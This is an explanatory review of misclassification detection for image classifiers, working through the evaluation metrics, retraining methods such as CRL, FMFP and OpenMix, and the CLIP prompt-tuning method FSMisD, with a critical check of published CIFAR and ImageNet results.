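# The cost of retraining misclassification detectors, and what small image benchmarks leave untested

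## What misclassification detection is and how it is measured

Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, is the task of identifying which of an image classifier's predictions are wrong, using a score attached to each one. The scores rank the predictions from most to least likely to be right, so that a person can check the ones at the bottom. Researchers have proposed many ways to improve this ranking, and a large share of them change how the classifier learns. These methods require training the classifier from scratch, which means fitting all of its weights from random initial values on the full training set.

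Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* that such methods require too much computation and work too poorly at the scale of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. They add that tests on small datasets don't examine changes in how images look after deployment or classes with very few examples. Their method, FSMisD, adapts a pre-trained model instead. Judging the dispute requires care with the metrics, because several of the usual ones can improve while the system as a whole gets worse.

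### The task

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class and predicts the class with the largest one. A confidence score is any number that should be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. The simplest choice is the largest probability itself, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) after the softmax function, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. MSP is the field's baseline and is hard to outperform.

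The decision rule has one setting, a threshold. The system accepts a prediction if its score reaches the threshold and flags it otherwise. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe a medical imaging system that handles the common, easy areas of a scan and refers unusual-looking areas to a radiologist. The hospital can choose the threshold using labelled images kept out of training. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) mention two practical targets for choosing it, which are to flag only 20% of cases or to let at most 5% errors remain. The share of predictions that the system accepts is its coverage, and the error rate among them is its selective risk. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers selective risk.

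Calibration and out-of-distribution detection use the same scores as misclassification detection but need different tests. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of all predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. Misclassification detection depends only on whether right predictions score higher than wrong ones. A classifier that gives every prediction a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right predictions from wrong ones. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated two models whose scores differ only by a shift. The models have different calibration errors but identical detection performance. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs from classes on which the classifier never trained. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection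 Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes tigers from lions. An out-of-distribution detector should flag a leopard or a car, while a misclassification detector should flag a tiger classified as a lion. They found that methods effective at misclassification detection did not do well on out-of-distribution inputs, and that popular out-of-distribution methods could harm misclassification detection.

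### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three small benchmarks, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and tiny-ImageNet. The table sets them beside ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 32 × 32 |
| tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 50 | 64 × 64 |
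| ImageNet | 1,000 | up to 1,300 | 50 | varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224 |

(For tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the test column counts the public validation images, on which most papers report.)

A standard ImageNet crop has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. The small datasets are also exactly balanced, with the same number of images in every class, so none of them has a rare class. ImageNet is little better for testing rare classes, because its training set is nearly balanced and its validation set is exactly balanced.

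The size of the test set matters because every detection metric depends on the errors the classifier makes. A classifier with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes 500 errors on 10,000 test images, while one with 71.44% accuracy on ImageNet makes 14,280 on 50,000. The most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier of Jaeger and colleagues was right on 98.76% of 9,000 test images, so it made only about 110 errors. At least one early paper, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), included ImageNet, according to Kim and colleagues' list of earlier benchmarks.

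### Ten predictions, worked through

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets three wrong. The table lists all ten from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk of accepting that prediction and every one above it.

| Place | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
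| 3 | 0.96 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.77 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.65 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose ten predictions are ranked from highest to lowest score, and the wrong ones are fourth, eighth and tenth. The seven correct and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs. Three correct predictions score above the first error, six above the second and all seven above the third, so 16 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 76.2%. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

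FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones. With seven correct predictions, reaching 95% means accepting all seven, so the threshold has to drop to 0.58. The system then also accepts two of the three errors, and FPR95 is 66.7%. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, and one correct prediction with a low score can raise it substantially.

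The last two columns of the table give the points on the risk-coverage curve. AURC, the area under that curve, is the average of the selective risks over all coverages, and lower is better. Here it is 15.3%, or 153.2 in thousandths, the unit most papers use.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite this average as a weighted count of errors, which shows how much each error contributes. An error in place k is included whenever at least k predictions are accepted, so in a test set of n predictions its weight is 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n. In the example, the errors in fourth, eighth and tenth place weigh 1.096, 0.336 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.532, which is divided by ten to give the AURC. The confident error in fourth place accounts for more than 70% of the total. In a very large test set the weight becomes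 −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that score no higher. An error in the middle of the ranking then weighs 0.69, and an error at the edge of the top hundredth weighs 4.6. The weights average exactly one over all places, so random scores have an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, which is 300 in the example.

### How AURC and E-AURC reveal the accuracy

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, since at full coverage the system accepts every error. Geifman and colleagues worked out how far above. Let r be the error rate. A perfect score puts all errors at the bottom, so selective risk is zero until coverage reaches 1 − r. Beyond that point every further prediction is an error, and after accepting a further share x the selective risk is x / (1 − r + x). Integrating from x = 0 to x = r gives approximately

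r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

For their CIFAR-100 classifier, with an error rate of about 29%, the exact sum is 48.02 thousandths and the formula gives 48.00. With only ten predictions, the exact sum is 64.7 and the formula gives 50.3, but on real test sets the gap is negligible. Excess AURC (E-AURC) is AURC minus this perfect-ranking value. For the ten predictions, it is 153.2 − 64.7 = 88.5.

AURC minus E-AURC therefore depends only on the error rate. Zeng and colleagues' ImageNet results for CoOp agree closely with the formula. CoOp is an earlier method that adapts the vision-language model CLIP by learning a few text-input vectors from a handful of images per class. (CLIP was pre-trained on pairs of images and texts, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the class names.) With 16 images per class, CoOp has an AURC of 104.04 and an E-AURC of 58.71, a difference of 45.33. The formula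 gives 45.34 for CoOp's reported accuracy of 71.44%.

This identity lets a reader work out accuracy when a table omits it. Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR comparison doesn't list accuracy, but their method's AURC of 4.78 and E-AURC of 3.62 on CIFAR-10 imply about 95.2%. The identity can also reveal errors. In a test with a different image encoder, ResNet-50, they report an accuracy of 65.71% for their method, but the AURC and E-AURC in the same row imply about 63.7%. CoOp's reported accuracy of 63.38% is consistent with its AURC and E-AURC. Unless the mistake is in the AURC columns, their method's accuracy gain over CoOp in that test is about 0.3 points rather than 2.3.

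The formula also explains why AURC figures differ so much between datasets. At a 5% error rate, typical of CIFAR-10, a perfect ranking scores 1.3 and a random one 50. At CoOp's ImageNet error rate, the values are 45.3 and 285.6. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, propose a rescaled version that puts perfect ranking at 0 and random ranking at 1. On that scale, the published figures put FSMisD at about 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet. Its ranking is therefore further from perfect on ImageNet, and the higher error rate explains only part of the rise in AURC.

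### When the method also changes the classifier

AUROC is a sound way to compare two scores for the same trained classifier, because both are evaluated on the same errors. A method that retrains the classifier changes the set of errors. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha and colleagues (2020) take the strict view that the AUROCs of different models are not comparable at all, because every model "induces its own binary classification problem".

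The ten predictions, made by classifier A, show what can go wrong. Classifier B gives the same scores in the same order, but it also gets the ninth-ranked prediction wrong. B is worse because it lets through three errors at 90% coverage, where A lets through two, and at least as many as A at every other coverage.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Metric favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | A |
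| AUROC | 76.2% | 87.5% | B |
| FPR95 | 66.7% | 25.0% | B |
| E-AURC (thousandths) | 88.5 | 61.7 | B |
| AURC (thousandths) | 153.2 | 174.3 | A |

B's additional error is easy to detect because it has a low score. AUROC averages over pairs of right and wrong answers, so adding an easy error raises the average. FPR95 falls because the threshold no longer has to drop far enough to include what was the lowest-scoring correct answer, which is now an error. AURC divides by the number of accepted predictions, regardless of how many are errors. If a right answer becomes wrong but keeps its place in the ranking, the error rate rises at every threshold that accepts it and falls at none, so AURC can only get worse.

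Ding and colleagues ran the same construction on a real network, a DenseNet with 95.30% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They counted its least confident correct predictions as wrong. With 300 such changes, accuracy fell to 92.30%, yet AUROC rose from 93.71% to 98.08%. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors, another common metric, rose from 43.36% to 91.64%. Only AURC got worse, as it should have, going from 4.38 to 6.05 thousandths. They add that E-AURC has the same fault as AUROC. Applying the identity to their numbers confirms this, since E-AURC falls from about 3.3 to about 3.0 thousandths after the changes.

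Galil and colleagues (2022) argue in *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* that low accuracy is likely to lead to a high AUROC only in artificial models. Across the 484 models they tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that low accuracy does not generally lead to a high AUROC, but weaker evidence about a comparison between two particular training methods, where a difference of a point or two may decide which one a paper recommends.

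Jaeger and colleagues found such a case in published work. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class, had achieved a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, a baseline that averages softmax outputs over repeated runs with randomly disabled units. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better (lower) AURC, at 67.0 versus 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and 5.23 versus 5.32 on CIFAR-10.

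AURC has the opposite weakness, because it can improve a great deal when detection hardly improves. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced a small convolutional network with a large pre-trained one on CIFAR-10, AURC fell from 5.6 to 0.95, while AUROC rose only from 93.7% to 94.9%. Most of the improvement in AURC came from accuracy, which rose from 94.35% to 98.76%. This is a real benefit for a hospital that wants fewer undetected errors, but it isn't evidence that a method ranks errors better, so AURC should be reported with accuracy.

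Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives confident errors too much weight. If classifier A's three errors move from places 4, 8 and 10 to places 3, 9 and 10, accuracy stays at 70% and AUROC at 76.2%, but AURC rises from 153.2 to 174.0, almost as much as B's additional error raised it. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones, so an error's weight falls linearly from the top place to the bottom. Both arrangements of A's errors then score 110, and B scores 130. The right weighting seems to depend on the use. A hospital that automates only the half of cases where the classifier is most confident has good reason to care most about errors near the top.

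The choice of metric affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the order of the scores on five of the datasets. A narrow lead in AURC may therefore come from one or two very confident mistakes, especially on CIFAR-10, where an accurate classifier makes few mistakes.

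## The case for training the classifier to recognise its own errors

Some researchers change how a classifier trains because overconfidence seems to come from training. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, so it pushes the classifier towards complete confidence on every training image, including blurred and ambiguous ones. The classifier is almost never given an example whose correct output is a middling probability.

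In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy and AUROC on test images throughout training. In the last phases, accuracy kept rising while AUROC fell, an effect they call "reliable overfitting". Stopping early preserves the AUROC but gives a much less accurate classifier.

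They also found that the choice of training method can change the ranking a great deal. Label smoothing, a popular way to reduce overconfidence, lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1. It cut the same network's AUROC from 90.76% to 81.89% because it lowered the confidence of correct predictions, making their scores overlap more with those of wrong ones. Temperature scaling, a correction applied after training, divides the network's raw outputs by a single learned number. Its improvement over MSP was negligible, even when they chose that number on the test set itself. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extends the finding to popular out-of-distribution methods.

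If one training method can cost nine points of AUROC, another might gain some.

### Using the record of right and wrong answers

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that a network learns easy images early and keeps getting them right, while hard images go back and forth. For each training image they record c, the share of epochs so far in which the classifier got it right. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.) They treat c as a rough estimate of the chance of being right, and they train the confidence score κ, usually MSP, to follow the same order. For two images i and j, their correctness ranking loss (CRL) is

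max(0, |cᵢ − cⱼ| − g(κᵢ − κⱼ)),

where g is 1 if cᵢ is larger, −1 if cⱼ is larger and 0 if they are equal.

Suppose the classifier has been right on image i in 90% of epochs and on image j in 40%. The loss is zero only if the confidence on i exceeds the confidence on j by at least 0.5. If the two confidences are 0.95 and 0.80, the gap is 0.15 and the loss is 0.35, so the next update widens the gap. Moon and colleagues add this loss to the cross-entropy with equal weight. They compare each image only with the next one in the batch, so a batch of 128 images needs 128 comparisons instead of the 8,128 possible. This adds almost no computation to an ordinary training run.

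CRL needs a full training run because of the record c. A finished classifier is right on nearly all its training images, so a record started then would be close to 1 for every image and would provide almost no ranking to learn. Moon and colleagues trained for 300 epochs.

"Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks" compares CRL with methods that average many outputs, including Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per image. CRL needs only one pass, yet it had the lowest AURC in six of nine combinations of network and dataset. The paper reports seven, but in its table another method is slightly ahead in three. Training several classifiers and averaging their outputs works better still. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, one CRL classifier had an AURC of 73.59 thousandths, and an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers had 54.91, partly because the ensemble was also more accurate.

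### Searching for flat minima

Zhu and colleagues propose to remedy reliable overfitting with FMFP (flat minima for failure prediction). A minimum is flat if the training loss stays low when the weights change a little. They reason that a small change in weights can easily flip a prediction with a narrow margin over the next class, but not one with a wide margin. They therefore conjecture that flat minima leave a larger confidence gap between right and wrong predictions, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

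FMFP combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over small ε of L(θ + ε),

where L is the training loss and ε a change in the weights. Each update first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It then computes the gradient at that worse point, returns to the original weights and applies the gradient there. This takes two gradient computations instead of one. The other technique, stochastic weight averaging, keeps a running average of the weights from successive checkpoints. If θ̄ is the average of n checkpoints, a new checkpoint θ changes it to (nθ̄ + θ)/(n + 1).

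Combining sharpness-aware minimisation with averaging does not always add much. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, sharpness-aware minimisation alone reached an AUROC of 93.73%, averaging alone 93.69% and both together 93.76%. The combination helped more on CIFAR-100 with the ConvMixer network, where the figures were 87.11%, 86.56% and 88.04%.

Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs from random weights. The averaging needs checkpoints from a training run, but neither formula requires that run to start from random weights, so one could apply both steps to a finished classifier, given the training images. That may be too late, however. *OpenMix*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, describes the loss of reliability in late training as irreversible. If this is right, the flat-minimum steps have to start before that loss begins.

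### Adding a class for none of the above

OpenMix gives the classifier an extra output, a reject class, and trains it with outlier images, which belong to none of the real classes. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the real classes when it sees an outlier. This helps the classifier detect new classes, but Zhu and colleagues found that it harms misclassification detection. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network (WRNet), Outlier Exposure raised FPR95 from 30.15% to 38.78%. It made the classifier less confident in its correct predictions, so they were harder to separate from wrong ones.

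OpenMix blends each outlier x̃ with an ordinary training image x, pixel by pixel:

new image = λx + (1 − λ)x̃.

The method blends the label in the same proportion. If λ is 0.7 and x shows a ship, the target is 0.7 for "ship" and 0.3 for the reject class. The method draws a new λ for each blend. The blends lie between the real classes and the outliers, where ordinary training has few examples, and using them trains the classifier to give intermediate probabilities there. At test time the method considers only the real classes, and the confidence score is ordinary MSP.

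The full gain requires both the reject class and the blended outliers. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, MSP had an AUROC of 90.13% after ordinary training and 92.09% with the full method. Adding the reject class with unblended outliers raised it only to 91.15%. Blending without a reject class, with the outlier's share of the label spread evenly over the real classes, lowered it to 87.13%. The outliers came from a collection of 300,000 random images with the CIFAR classes removed, but even Gaussian noise gave a notable improvement.

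Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, get a none-of-the-above class without any outliers. Softmax probabilities have to sum to 1 over the known classes, so an image that fits none of them can still get a high score. Their one-versus-all training replaces the single choice among K classes with K separate yes-or-no decisions. Each class i has a raw output gᵢ, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability pᵢ between 0 and 1. If y is the correct class, the loss is

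−log p_y − Σ log(1 − pᵢ), summed over all the other classes i.

They then combine the K decisions into one set of probabilities, exp(gᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)). This is the softmax formula with an extra 1 in the denominator, which acts as an additional class whose raw output is fixed at zero. If two classes have raw outputs of −3 and −5, softmax gives the first class 88%, although both outputs are strongly negative. The one-versus-all formula gives it under 5% and assigns almost all the rest to the additional class, which means "none of the above".

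One-versus-all training has two problems. On CIFAR-100, every image is a positive example for one decision and a negative example for 99, and the sigmoid's gradient vanishes when the raw output is extreme. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a small amount of the ordinary multi-class loss. Their hybrid was 78.60% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.83% for a conventional classifier, and they report competitive misclassification detection.

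Cheng and colleagues and the OpenMix group both trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR, but neither method depends on what happened in the early epochs. OpenMix changes the last layer and the training images, and one could make the same changes with a pre-trained network. Cheng and colleagues say their method can work with a frozen vision transformer, learning only a representative point for each class. Of the four methods, only CRL seems to need the history of a training run.

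### ConfidNet keeps the classifier

ConfidNet (2019) is a clearer exception to Zeng and colleagues' statement that existing methods "all require training from scratch". It freezes a trained classifier's weights and then trains only a second network, which estimates the true-class probability, meaning the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. If the classifier calls a lion a tiger with probability 0.6 and gives "lion" 0.3, MSP is 0.6 but the true-class probability is 0.3. With K classes, a true-class probability above one half guarantees that the prediction is right, and one below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong. The second network has to estimate this probability because the true class of a new image is unknown.

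The published figures fit this design. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, the OpenMix paper lists an AURC of 113.23 and an E-AURC of 51.93 with MSP, and an AURC of 108.46 and an E-AURC of 47.15 with ConfidNet's score. The gap between AURC and E-AURC is 61.3 in both cases, so the two scores belong to classifiers of the same accuracy, about 67%. AUROC was also higher with ConfidNet's score than with MSP, at 87.17% against 85.85% on CIFAR-100 and 92.05% against 91.18% on CIFAR-10. Since the errors stayed the same, these gains reflect better ranking.

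The second network learns to recognise errors from the classifier's mistakes on its training images, but a modern classifier makes few or none, so it has few examples to learn from. The OpenMix group gave this as their reason for comparing OpenMix with ConfidNet only on VGG-16. OpenMix did much better there, with an AURC of 73.44 on CIFAR-100, but its AURC and E-AURC imply an accuracy of about 74%, seven points higher than that of ConfidNet's classifier. Moon and colleagues' ordinary VGG-16 classifier had 73.49% accuracy and an AURC of 77.33. Most of OpenMix's lead therefore probably comes from a weak baseline, whose figures the group copied from an earlier paper on ConfidNet.

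### The CIFAR results, checked

Zeng and colleagues collected results for MSP, CRL and FMFP and describe the network only as a "CNN" (convolutional neural network). The table shows their AUROC figures, in percent, beside those from the paper that introduced FMFP, which reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Source and network | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, CRL | CIFAR-10, FMFP | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, CRL | CIFAR-100, FMFP |
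|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, CNN | 92.77 | 93.46 | 94.81 | 86.98 | 87.79 | 88.32 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet110 | 90.76 ± 0.60 | 92.86 ± 0.17 | 93.76 ± 0.10 | 85.00 ± 0.35 | 86.32 ± 0.24 | 87.24 ± 0.12 |
| Zhu and colleagues, WRNet | 93.24 ± 0.15 | 94.24 ± 0.23 | 95.43 ± 0.07 | 87.75 ± 0.30 | 88.77 ± 0.35 | 89.53 ± 0.10 |
| Zhu and colleagues, DenseNet | 92.87 ± 0.44 | 93.64 ± 0.18 | 94.92 ± 0.19 | 86.46 ± 0.31 | 87.19 ± 0.25 | 87.75 ± 0.20 |
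| Zhu and colleagues, ConvMixer | 92.02 ± 0.96 | 93.27 ± 0.21 | 94.75 ± 0.19 | 86.28 ± 0.18 | 87.59 ± 0.31 | 88.04 ± 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues' figures match no row exactly, but all six lie within the range of the four networks, and on CIFAR-10 they are within 0.2 points of DenseNet's. The methods rank in the same order everywhere, with FMFP first and MSP last. Moon and colleagues' main tables give AURC instead of AUROC for error detection, so they can confirm only the direction of CRL's effect. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, CRL lowered AURC by 34% in Moon and colleagues' experiments and by 24% in those of Zhu and colleagues.

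The AURC columns in Zeng and colleagues' table are harder to trust. CRL does worse than MSP on both datasets, at 6.23 versus 5.94 on CIFAR-10 and 62.44 versus 60.16 on CIFAR-100, whereas Zhu and colleagues found CRL ahead in all eight comparisons. This seems to be because the MSP row comes from a different classifier. The table also includes MaxLogit, which uses the largest raw output as the score and leaves the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy should match that of MSP. But the differences between AURC and E-AURC imply accuracies of 95.1% for MSP and just under 93% for MaxLogit on CIFAR-10, and 78.0% and 76.3% on CIFAR-100. An unusually accurate baseline makes retraining look less useful than it is.

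Zhu and colleagues' results better indicate how large the gains are. FMFP raised AUROC by 2.05 to 3.00 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.29 to 2.24 points on CIFAR-100. CRL raised it by 0.77 to 2.10 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.73 to 1.32 points on CIFAR-100.

FMFP improves error detection without lowering accuracy. When the OpenMix group reran it on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.64 points across all three networks. In the same reruns, CRL lowered accuracy by 0.45 to 0.67 points, so some of its gain in AUROC may come only from errors that are easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, however, Moon and colleagues found that CRL raised accuracy by 0.57 to 1.43 points.

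In the reruns, FMFP had a higher AUROC than OpenMix with all three networks, for example 94.07% versus 92.09% with ResNet110, but OpenMix had the higher accuracy each time. With WRNet, combining the two methods lowered FPR95 to 18.78%, from 25.20% for FMFP alone, although with DenseNet the combination had a slightly lower AUROC than FMFP alone. FMFP was still the strongest retrained method in Zeng and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

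Even the best of these classifiers would let many errors through. On CIFAR-100, FMFP's FPR95 was between 56% and 63%.

### Why small tests are useful

Zhu and colleagues' two main tables cover ten training methods, four networks and two datasets, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 240 trained classifiers. The same design on ImageNet would need 240 full training runs, more than most research groups could carry out.

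Repeated training runs matter because the gains are often no larger than the variation between runs. With ConvMixer on CIFAR-10, CRL led MSP by an average of 1.25 points, but MSP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.96 points between runs. If the variation is roughly normal, a researcher who trained each method once would find MSP ahead about one time in ten. FMFP's gains on CIFAR-10 are several times the spread with every network, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Zeng and colleagues report a single figure for each method and no spread.

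Small datasets also make it practical to train a separate classifier for each variant of a method, so researchers can vary one thing at a time. The OpenMix ablation did this and showed that blending alone is harmful. An experiment with one large run per method can show that the whole method works, but not which part is responsible.

The spread between runs still understates the uncertainty. Every run uses the same 10,000 test images, so the spread reflects randomness in training but not in the choice of test images. It also leaves out the effect of the training recipe. For CRL with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 92.86 ± 0.17 in the first of their papers and 93.59 ± 0.05 in the second. The first paper held back a tenth of the training images for validation, and the two papers used different learning-rate schedules. The difference of 0.73 points is about as large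 as CRL's gain over MSP with DenseNet.

The choice of network can matter more than the method. On CIFAR-100, WRNet with ordinary training and MSP had a higher AUROC than ResNet110 with FMFP, 87.75% versus 87.24%. Most of the evidence also comes from one group. Zhen Cheng and Xu-Yao Zhang co-wrote the FMFP, OpenMix and one-versus-all papers, as well as Zeng and colleagues' paper, which criticises all three. They know the methods' costs first-hand, but of these three methods and CRL, only CRL has results here from more than one laboratory.

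## The case for adapting a pre-trained vision-language model

Zeng and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain a classifier with methods like CRL and FMFP before each deployment. They think this is also why the methods remain untested under domain shift, a change in how images look. They propose adapting CLIP instead, using a few labelled images per class.

They don't directly test their claim that retrained methods are ineffective on large datasets. They ran no retrained method on ImageNet because of the computation required, and their ImageNet tables compare only different ways of using CLIP.

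### How FSMisD works

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors with the same number of dimensions. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a tiger". It compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. CLIP then divides the similarities by a temperature T and applies a softmax to turn the results into probabilities.

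Like CoOp, FSMisD leaves both encoders unchanged and learns a text prompt for each class, which consists of 16 learnable vectors followed by the class name. Unlike CoOp, it also uses training examples on which the classifier should be unsure. Sorting real images by ambiguity would take too much labour, so Zeng and colleagues make these examples from the ordinary training images. They take several random crops of each image and compare every crop with the text vector of the image's class. The most similar crop serves as the normal training example. The least similar becomes a pseudo-error, a stand-in for an image that the classifier might get wrong. In a photograph of a tiger, the most similar crop might show the head and the least similar mostly grass.

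The pseudo-errors need something to match, so FSMisD also learns negative prompts, which contain learnable vectors but no class name. They play much the same part as the reject class in OpenMix, but without any outlier images. For a pseudo-error with image vector q, the negative loss is

−log [ N / (N + P) ],

where N is the sum of exp(cos(q, n)/T) over all negative prompts n, and P is the same sum over all class prompts. The loss falls when q is closer to the negative prompts and further from the class prompts. Since the image encoder doesn't change, training can only achieve this by moving the prompts.

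A further loss, which Zeng and colleagues call an orthogonalisation loss, is meant to keep the negative prompts different from one another. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of them. This average equals the squared length of the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length one, so it is lowest when the scaled vectors sum to zero, not when they are perpendicular. For two vectors, the loss is 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

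The total loss is

cross-entropy + 5 × negative loss + 0.5 × orthogonalisation loss.

Training lasts 30 epochs. At test time FSMisD does not use the negative prompts, and its confidence score is ordinary MSP over the real classes. Any improvement therefore has to come from how training changed the class prompts.

### A small lead over ordinary prompt tuning

The table gives the ImageNet results for CoOp and FSMisD with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, all in percent.

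| Images per class | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CoOp | 68.59 | 81.58 | 70.53 |
| 1 | FSMisD | 68.99 | 81.85 | 70.78 |
| 4 | CoOp | 69.72 | 82.24 | 70.32 |
| 4 | FSMisD | 70.09 | 82.54 | 70.08 |
| 16 | CoOp | 71.44 | 82.83 | 69.44 |
| 16 | FSMisD | 72.01 | 83.07 | 67.65 |

FSMisD's lead in AUROC is between 0.24 and 0.30 points, and with one image per class its FPR95 is slightly worse than CoOp's, although Zeng and colleagues describe the improvements as remarkable on all metrics. The clearest gain is in FPR95 with 16 images per class. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions would let through about 9,470 of FSMisD's 13,995 errors, compared with about 9,920 of CoOp's 14,280. FSMisD would therefore accept about 450 fewer errors, but more than a fifth of the predictions it accepted would still be wrong.

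The tables give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 83% on ImageNet has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of test images alone. FSMisD's lead in AUROC is probably real, because it holds at all three sizes and testing both methods on the same images cancels some of that error. The lead shrinks to 0.12 points with the ResNet-50 encoder, and is 0.33 points on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes.

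LoCoOp, a prompt-tuning method for out-of-distribution detection, had a lower AUROC than CoOp at every training set size in the table. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp's AUROC was 82.03%. This fits the earlier finding on small datasets that methods for detecting new classes can harm misclassification detection.

On CIFAR, FSMisD has a lower AUROC than the best retrained methods. It scores 93.06% on CIFAR-10 and 87.02% on CIFAR-100, 1.75 and 1.30 points below FMFP, and CRL also scores higher on both. It beats MSP on an ordinary classifier by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on CIFAR-100. However, its FPR95 is lower than FMFP's, at 29.06% versus 31.65% on CIFAR-10 and 59.61% versus 61.03% on CIFAR-100.

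Zeng and colleagues blame image resolution, since CLIP was trained on much larger images than CIFAR's. They point out that zero-shot CLIP, which uses hand-written prompts and no labelled images, is about equally accurate on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (68.7% and 68.6%), although ImageNet has ten times as many classes. The explanation is plausible, and it means CIFAR is a poor test of what CLIP can do. But FSMisD still has no result in which it beats a strong retrained method in AUROC.

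### The negative loss does not help by itself

With four images per class, Zeng and colleagues added the losses one at a time.

| Training loss | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 69.71 | 82.41 | 70.25 | 115.17 |
| With the negative loss | 69.73 | 82.25 | 70.37 | 115.76 |
| With the negative and orthogonalisation losses | 70.09 | 82.54 | 70.08 | 112.61 |

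They conclude that the negative loss is beneficial, but adding it alone to cross-entropy made AUROC, FPR95 and AURC slightly worse. Only combining it with the orthogonalisation loss improved AUROC over cross-entropy alone, by 0.13 points. CoOp, which also trains prompts with cross-entropy alone, reached an AUROC of 82.24% with the same number of images, 0.17 points below their own cross-entropy result. That difference is larger than the full method's gain. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors was highest with cross-entropy alone, at 64.64% versus 64.41% for the full method.

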